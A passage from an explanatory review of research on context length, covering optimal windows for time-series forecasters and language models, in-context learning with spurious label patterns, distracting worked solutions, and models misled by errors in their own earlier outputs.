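This is because $D$ points scattered through $d$ dimensions lie about $D^{-1/d}$ apart, and the squared error grows with the square of that distance. Halving the factor $D^{-2/d}$ takes four times as many windows when $d = 4$ and about a thousand times as many when $d = 20$. This is much the same problem as coverage, so the best window grows very slowly with the amount of data.

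The best window also depends on how soon old values stop being useful. It was under 30 days for exchange rates, even with all the available data, and over 300 hours for the power-grid readings, even with only 11% of the data. Model size mattered less. Widening a model left the best window roughly unchanged if the model was too small, and shortened it if the model already overfitted.

Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting*, tested much longer windows on the same kind of power-grid readings. They used PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments called patches. Lengthening its window from 720 to 3,000 hours raised its squared error by 68%. They attribute the increase to diluted attention, because the entropy of the model's attention rose from 95% of its maximum with a 336-hour window to 99% with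 a 3,000-hour one. But 95% is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 35 of the 42 patches, so the model was hardly selective even with the shorter window.

A shortage of data explains the result at least as well. The training data cover 8,640 hours, enough for 12 non-overlapping windows of 720 hours but fewer than three of 3,000. Overlapping windows provide thousands of examples, but neighboring examples are nearly identical. The experiment also used only one random seed.

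### Forecasters pretrained on many series

Much larger datasets seem to make longer windows useful. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, pretrained a forecaster on about 230 billion real observations from many fields, plus artificial series. Increasing its training context from 2,048 to 8,192 steps lowered its error from 0.721 to 0.696, where 1 is the error of a forecast that repeats the last season's values. The training data overlapped with some of the tests, but this was true at every context length.

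Thousands of old values help with forecasting even though the next value often depends only on the last few. Suppose that in half of all series, the next value is 0.3 times the latest one plus noise, and in the other half it is −0.3 times the latest one plus noise. After a value of 1, the best forecast is 0.3 for the first kind of series and −0.3 for the second. A model that sees only the latest value can't tell which kind it has, so it should forecast 0. Older values don't directly affect the next one, but they show which kind of series this is.

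*Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (Butera, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the next value depends on the last $P$ values, and those values leave some relevant doubt about which process produced them, a model shared across many processes can reach the lowest possible error only with a window longer than $P$. The extra squared error is the average variance among the forecasts of the remaining candidate processes. In the example, it is 0.09 after a value of 1.

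They also gave two pretrained forecasters the latest 24 hours and an older stretch of the same series, with a two-week gap between them. On most of the four real datasets, lengthening the older stretch helped much as lengthening an ordinary window did. They conclude that the models use part of their input to identify the process. But traffic and electricity use repeat every week, so values from before the gap may also have helped predict the next day directly.

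In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem with a simulation. They generated different earlier histories for the same last 96 values, some following the 0.3 rule and some the −0.3 rule, so a model could identify the rule only from the older values. When they extended the context of TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained forecaster, from 96 values to 2,048, its error fell from 0.32 to 0.13.

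When training data comes from varied sources, a longer history can legitimately improve a model's predictions by helping it recognize the source of a series. But recognizing the source also lets the model rely on a spurious cue only for series from certain sources.

#### Did scale move the best length?

Dai, Liu and colleagues also compared 21 pretrained forecasters on 23 tasks. For the eight models and 12 tasks with results at every context length, going from 1,024 to 2,048 steps lowered the error by 3.5% on average, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 lowered it by 1.3%. Beyond that, errors rose slightly. The researchers fitted a formula in which the best context length $L^*$ depends on the number of parameters $N$:

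$$\ln L^* = \frac{\gamma + \beta \ln N}{2q}.$$

The constant $\beta$, which sets the effect of model size, came out very small. On the same eight models and 12 tasks, increasing model size from 10 million to a billion parameters raised the best length by only about 28%, from about 3,600 steps to about 4,600. Even this effect is uncertain, since a formula that left out model size predicted the errors about as well. A formula in which the error levels off instead of rising also predicted them about as well, so the small increases in error beyond 4,096 steps may not mean much.

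The context lengths that developers chose for training may matter more. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) tested pretrained forecasters on ten tasks with at least 50,000 steps each. No model scored higher overall beyond its training context length than at or below it, though some individual tasks peaked later. A window longer than any in training is a distribution shift. The best length of around 4,000 steps could therefore partly reflect how the models were trained, especially since the forecaster from Wen, Gifford and colleagues was still improving when they trained it on windows of 8,192 steps.

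The useful context grew from tens or hundreds of steps on the small datasets to thousands on the large ones, while model size hardly affected it. The comparison is loose because the tasks and networks also changed, but it is evidence against the idea that long histories harm performance by a fixed amount. It also suggests that a bigger model is not a substitute for more data.

### Language models trained on longer passages

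Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models in *Information Abundance Paradox*. They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on Project Gutenberg books, with context lengths from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They kept only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that a longer context would contain more of the same book instead of pieces of several books. Each model processed 10 billion tokens, in four passes over the same 2.5 billion.

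On tests of language understanding and on multiple-choice questions without supporting text, scores rose until the training context reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined. For predicting ordinary text, the best length was about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes and persisted with two other ways of encoding token positions.

The researchers' explanation is that training does less to make a model memorize what it can look up in its context. Suppose a novel mentions a captain's home town in chapter two and again in chapter three. A model trained with a short context can predict the second mention only if its weights store the fact, while one trained with a long context can copy the name from chapter two. If someone later asks about the captain without supplying the book, the long-context model may be unable to answer.

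They support this with a proposition. Let $\tau$ be the task that the training data come from, $W$ the trained weights, and $I(W;\tau)$ the information that the weights contain about the task. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information that allows a model with context length $k$ to keep its average loss at or below $\rho$. Then for any longer context length $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho).$$

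The proof is that a model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and do exactly what the model with the shorter context does. Any weights good enough for the short context are therefore good enough for the long one, and the extra tokens may reduce what is required of the weights.

This doesn't show that training will leave out the information a model can do without. By the same reasoning, a long-context model could store everything a short-context model stores without losing anything.

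#### Other reasons for the decline

Many of the test inputs were short, and training with long contexts includes few predictions from short inputs. With a training context of 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the predictions in training have fewer than 512 tokens before them, compared with fewer than 2% at 32,768. Uzunoglu and colleagues found some evidence that the best training length depends on the length of the test inputs, which could explain why the peak came later for predicting ordinary text. Part of the decline may therefore come from the mismatch between training and test lengths and have little to do with stored knowledge.

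Longer contexts also reduced the number of passages in each training step, since a step always used about a million tokens. That is 2,048 passages of 512 tokens but only 32 passages of 32,768. Each step therefore probably had fewer independent examples, because tokens from the same passage are related, like frames from a single robot demonstration.

The researchers did not train every model with the same amount of computation, but this does not explain the decline, because the models that did worse received more. The model with 259 million parameters took about 28 hours of processor time at the shortest context and 83 at the longest. Matching the computation would have meant training the longer-context models on fewer tokens.

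Scale is a bigger limitation. These models are tiny by current standards, and their training data, a collection of books repeated four times, is neither as large nor as varied as the optimistic view requires. Uzunoglu and colleagues do report that long-context versions of two larger model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, score lower than the short-context versions. But the long-context versions also had further training, so context length was not the only difference.

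#### Changing relevance instead of length

Their fine-tuning experiment is a better test of the explanation because it separates relevance from length. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to answer questions about health, economics, law or psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the same field as the question.

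Models whose training documents were more relevant did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse when the test included no documents, and much worse when the test documents supported a wrong answer. All the models trained with the same number of documents, so extra length cannot have caused the difference.

The effects of updating different layers also fit the explanation. When the researchers updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which earlier research links to stored facts, the models performed better without documents. When they updated only the attention layers, the models depended more on the documents.

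The documents were relevant in training, and using them was a sensible way to find the answer, so this is not a spurious correlation like the coffee robot's clock. Problems arise later, when the documents are missing or wrong. A model that had latched onto an irrelevant detail would need a different remedy. Here, removing the relevant documents from training would make the model less dependent on them but also worse at using them.

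A longer context does not always create this dependence, either. The researchers trained very small models on four artificial tasks, varying the number of worked examples before each question. They tested the models with examples that followed either the right rule or a consistently wrong one. For simple operations on bits and on strings of characters, the gap between the two test results grew as the number of examples before each training question increased. The gap did not change for arithmetic, and for a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, it changed only at the longest length.

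Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to depend on the context only when this is easier than learning the rule. In the two tasks where dependence grew, the average gradient size during training also shrank. They take this as a sign of a simpler solution, though the measure is indirect. It is also debatable whether a model is wrong to follow a different rule when the examples in its context consistently show it, since a user who supplies such examples may want the model to follow them.

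### Fine-tuning on long inputs can help with short ones

In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found no such harm on most short tasks. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had a context of 512,000 tokens, and fine-tuned it separately on five datasets, using a billion tokens each time. They then tested all five versions on nine short-input benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense.

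| Fine-tuning data | Length of inputs | Average score on short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | Short | 53.41 |
| Tulu v2 | Short | 57.48 |
| LongAlpaca | Long | 58.20 |
| LongMIT | Long | 57.83 |
| ChatQA2 | Long | 58.33 |

All three versions trained on long inputs did better than both versions trained on short ones. But the two short-input versions scored four points apart, and the better one was less than one point behind the long-input versions. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that long inputs necessarily do damage, but it is only weak evidence that length itself helped, because the datasets also differ in content.

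Most of their closer analysis compares ChatQA2 with UltraChat. The ChatQA2 model was slightly better at naming capital cities from memory, at 92.5% against 90.6%, so its recall of those facts had not been weakened by long inputs. But it was much easier to mislead. The researchers told each model that a Chinese city was a new city in the United States, then asked whether it was in China. The UltraChat model answered from its pretraining knowledge 99.8% of the time, compared with only 50% for the ChatQA2 model.

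This result is consistent with Uzunoglu and colleagues' view that training can shift a model toward relying on its context, and it also shows that the model can do so without forgetting what it knows. The most likely reason for the different results on short tasks is that Zheng and colleagues' model had already learned most of its facts before fine-tuning, while the models trained on books had to learn everything with the long context.

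Training on a mix of long and short inputs made the ChatQA2 model's preference for its context less extreme. An even mix also gave the best results on a set of school mathematics problems, though training only on long inputs was best on a broad test of knowledge.

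## Language models given longer prompts: false patterns, distractors and their own mistakes

A trained language model adapts to its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists several animal descriptions with labels, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", and ends with an unlabeled description, the model usually supplies a label of the same kind. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

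The examples in a prompt serve as training data, so they too can contain false cues. With few examples, several irrelevant features will match the labels by chance. Suppose a prompt has eight labeled examples, and an irrelevant yes-or-no feature, such as whether a description contains a comma, varies like a coin toss. The feature matches all eight labels with a probability of 1/256, so among 1,000 such independent features, about four will match perfectly. With 16 examples, the expected number falls to 0.015. A longer prompt should therefore help an ideal learner, because each new example eliminates about half of the remaining false cues.

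### Examples that all have the same label

Extra examples rule out a false rule only if some of them contradict it. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested prompts in which none did. It used six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model saw eight labeled examples and then a description of a dog. When the examples had a balanced mix of "cat" and "dog" labels, the models preferred "dog" 51% to 86% of the time. When all eight labels were "cat", no model preferred "dog" more than 12% of the time, and four never did.

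The prompts were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86% to 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and to zero when all eight were. A single correct "dog" example just before the question raised accuracy from zero to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

The models had recognized the dog, so learning the causal feature evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Liu estimated the answer that Llama 3.2 1B would give if it stopped at each layer. Some of the middle layers gave the right answer almost every time, even when every label was "cat", but the last few layers replaced it. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention output of three layers from a run with balanced labels into a run with identical ones. This closed 98% of the gap between the two runs in the probability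 of "dog".

The models may not have been wrong, since "always answer cat" fits all eight examples and a reader might reasonably conclude that this is the task. Liu argues against that reading with another test, whose labels were five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". If labels without a coherent meaning carry no information, a model should fall back on what it has learned about animals. Four models gave the nonsense words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. But nonsense labels do show what sort of word comes next in this text, so a good text predictor would also give "dog" a low probability. The answer "cat" is still a mistake for a user who happened to pick eight cats as examples.

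Chat models may be less prone to it. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, the usual chat formatting reduced the gap between balanced and identical labels to 18 percentage points.

### Looking for a pattern in a very long prompt

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on long prompts containing a great deal of evidence. In their six pattern-learning tasks, the prompt is a record of past behavior or events, and the model must predict what comes next. In one task, the model is given many rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two simulated players with fixed strategies and must estimate the probability of each player's next move. In another, it is given a strong chess player's recent games and must predict that player's move in a position that player has not faced before. Others involve market prices, news events and the preferences of a simulated conference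 organizer who ranks papers.

Six state-tracking tasks serve as a comparison, such as following balls under cups through a long series of swaps or working out what a file contains after many edits. More history should make the answer easier to predict in pattern learning, but it only makes these tasks longer.

The table gives scores for some of the models, including leading systems released by July 2026. A score of 1 means one standard deviation above a task's average across all models and lengths.

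| Model | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 64,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 2.04 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
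| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.68 | 1.34 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.12 | −0.62 |
| Simple guessing rule | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

All 30 models got worse at state tracking between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. In pattern learning, 26 models scored lower at the end of that range than at the start, despite having 16 times as much to learn from, and the other four scored higher. Some of the declines are small. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell less than the guessing rule's, which suggests that the tasks themselves got slightly harder. In the ranking task, for example, longer prompts come with more papers to rank. The researchers also gave the commercial models only 50 questions per task, so differences of a few tenths could be chance.

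Yen and colleagues looked through some of the models' written reasoning for the causes of failure. In one market task, GPT-OSS-120B had to predict a price movement from a list of numbers. It found that the answer in the first example equaled the last number in the list, checked this against the second example, and adopted it as the rule. It did not use the rest of the 128,000-token prompt, and it got the answer wrong. The prompt contained more examples, which should have eliminated this false pattern.

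The researchers report that models "can assume spurious patterns" but don't say how often. Other failures had a simpler cause, as when one Qwen3.5 model wrote out the cup swaps one by one and ran out of output tokens at number 817. Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens generally made little difference. Yen and colleagues did not edit the prompts to find out which cues the models were using, for instance by adding early examples that break the last-number rule. It is therefore impossible to tell from the overall scores how much of the decline comes from false patterns.

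### Worked solutions that compete with the question

Even examples with correct answers can mislead a model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, compared automatic ways of improving a prompt. One simple method added the model's own successful solutions to other problems. These were the results for Ministral 3 8B on a set of competition mathematics problems.

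| Solutions added to the prompt | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Replies that gave the answer to an added problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 87.5% | Not applicable |
| Three, chosen at random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One, similar to the question | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three, similar to the question | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

The similar solutions were much longer because they came from problems the model had sometimes failed. Cutting them from three to one brought the prompt back to its earlier length and accuracy back to 68.5%, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra length had lowered accuracy.

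The last column shows that in nearly two thirds of cases, the model answered one of the added problems instead of the one at the end. This error is different from finding a false rule in the examples or reasoning badly about the right problem because the prompt is long. The result resembles that of the retrieval test in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, where statements similar to the relevant one did far more harm than neutral filler.

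The table does not isolate the effect of length. Three random solutions and three similar ones give the model the same number of wrong problems it could answer, so that number alone can't explain the jump from 15% to 64%. But the similar solutions were longer as well as closer to the question. Going from three similar solutions to one reduced both the length and the number of competing problems. A prompt with one similar solution and 7,000 tokens of neutral text would have separated the effect of length from the effect of competing problems.

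Zhang and colleagues ran another control that comes closer, in which they rewrote each problem so that the same method would solve it and used the rewritten problem with its solution as an ideal example. One ideal example helped considerably more than unrelated examples. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating the ideal example or adding unrelated ones. Both kinds of padding helped at first, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy eventually fell below what the model achieved with no examples.

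The researchers conclude that length alone can do harm. The repeated example contains nothing irrelevant, so this test is better evidence than the comparison in the table. But they seem to have removed pairs with the same final answer, so each repetition would add both length and another chance for the model to copy a wrong answer. They don't report how often the model did so in this test.

Added solutions do not always lower accuracy either. The method that lowered Ministral's accuracy to 26.5% raised Gemma 4's on the same problems from 67.7% to 74.1%. Much of this gain may have come from showing Gemma how to format its answers, since it scored about 91% without any examples when another model extracted its final answers.

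### Padding with no pattern in it

A test of length alone needs padding that contains nothing to copy and no rule to infer. Du and colleagues came close to this by padding questions with blank space. They also made the relevant passage easy to find by placing it at the start of the prompt, with the question at the end. In one example, the passage said that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that it had no value for x2 and could not find x3.

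Blank space that is the same for every question favors no particular wrong answer, so a false cue is an unlikely explanation. Dilution is a better candidate, but it can't explain all the results. When Du and colleagues masked the blank space so that it received no attention, Llama 3.1 8B still fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list. They link this drop, as Liu does, to the unfamiliar gap in position that masking leaves. In another test, they closed the gap between the passage and the question by putting the blank space before both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. Dilution could explain this drop, since the blank tokens again received attention. Length therefore seems to reduce accuracy in at least two ways that don't involve a false cue.

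Their proposed remedy works for either. The model first recites the relevant passage, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Ordinary text is a riskier kind of padding, because irrelevant text can push answers in a consistent direction. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for short instructions that don't mention the task but still change how well a model does it. With their best instructions, Qwen3.5 27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% with a standard request to think step by step. Instructions about being first made models choose option A, usually more often than a direct order to pick the first answer did. Because these instructions were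 found by a deliberate search, the results don't show how often ordinary filler has such an effect.

### A prompt full of the model's own mistakes

In a long conversation or task, much of the prompt is the model's earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to study the effect of errors in that output. The prompt gives a number for each word in a list. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

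Mistakes accumulate on a long task even if the error rate never changes. If each turn is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of turns that a model can complete without a mistake in half of its attempts is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If a model gets each turn right with a constant, independent probability of $p = 0.99$, it has about a 50% chance of making a mistake within 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best of seven open models, was almost perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

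To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which is an effect of length. When more of them were wrong, accuracy fell further, although the history was the same length.

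Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from next-token training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way. Suppose that 99% of the calculations in the training data are by careful writers who make errors 1% of the time, and the rest are by careless writers who make them 30% of the time. Before seeing any answers, an ideal predictor would predict an error rate of 1.3%. After two wrong answers, the odds are about nine to one that the writer is careless, and the predicted error rate rises to 27%. A better predictor of text would make this adjustment more reliably, so more training data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

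#### How far it resembles copycat behavior

In both cases, earlier outputs influence the next one in a way that suits the training data but does harm in use. The traffic-light copier repeats its last action, so it goes wrong even after a correct history, as soon as the light turns green. Repetition can't explain the adding model's successes or failures, because its total changes at nearly every turn. Instead, its tendency to make mistakes carries over, and its extra errors depend on errors already in the prompt.

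Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine player, which treats its own choices as if an expert had made them, is a closer match. The adding model also treats its own answers as evidence about who is writing. In ordinary use, each new mistake would strengthen that evidence. But the researchers wrote the history themselves, so their test shows how past errors affect a single answer, without new errors feeding into later answers.

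#### Reasoning before answering

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results instead of likely continuations. The other is that the prompt leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If the second reason is the main one, these models avoid the effect largely because they don't use the earlier answers. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped models that don't reason. Asking those models to work step by step or to check their answers did not eliminate the effect.

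Reasoning does not always protect models from false cues, because the reasoning becomes part of the input too. *LEAPS* found that several reasoning models did worse than their base models, and that GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning led it to adopt the last-number rule. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning makes models rely more on spurious correlations. The researchers built these tasks to provoke failures in models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning got longer.

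### Do larger models cope better?

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be more easily misled. It derives the optimal solutions for two very simplified transformers. The smaller models concentrated on the most important hidden features of the examples, while the larger ones covered more features and were therefore more sensitive to noise. This fits how chance correlations arise, since the more features there are, the more of them will match by chance. The paper also reports preliminary support from experiments on large language models.

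Later experiments support only part of this. In Liu's tests with identical labels, the largest model had the largest drop, 86 points. But every model ended near zero, so the size of the drop mainly reflects how well each model did with balanced labels. The results show that an 8-billion-parameter model is also affected, but not that it is more sensitive than a smaller one.

Sinha and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it separates the effect of length from the effect of content. When the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length was largely no longer a problem for models of that size. They still made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes.

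Du and colleagues also found that the larger commercial models of the time were less sensitive to length. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three numbers perfectly at every length. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics and one point on general knowledge. The published results for Claude are hard to trust because the figures for two different tasks are identical. The larger models differ from small ones in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size alone made the difference. Even so, scale seems to help models use relevant input in a long prompt much more than it helps them avoid following a bad pattern.

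More examples can weaken a bad pattern. Liu cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) as showing that large numbers of examples can overcome a model's biases. Zhang and colleagues cite a later study in which a few examples helped and many hurt, and results for the 2026 models in *LEAPS* were mixed. The content of the examples probably explains some of this disagreement. When Liu increased the number of examples from eight to 16 but gave them all the same label, Pythia-1B still scored zero. If every label is "cat", 16 examples fit the rule "always answer cat" as well as eight do. One example with a different label, in the right place, was enough to rule it out.
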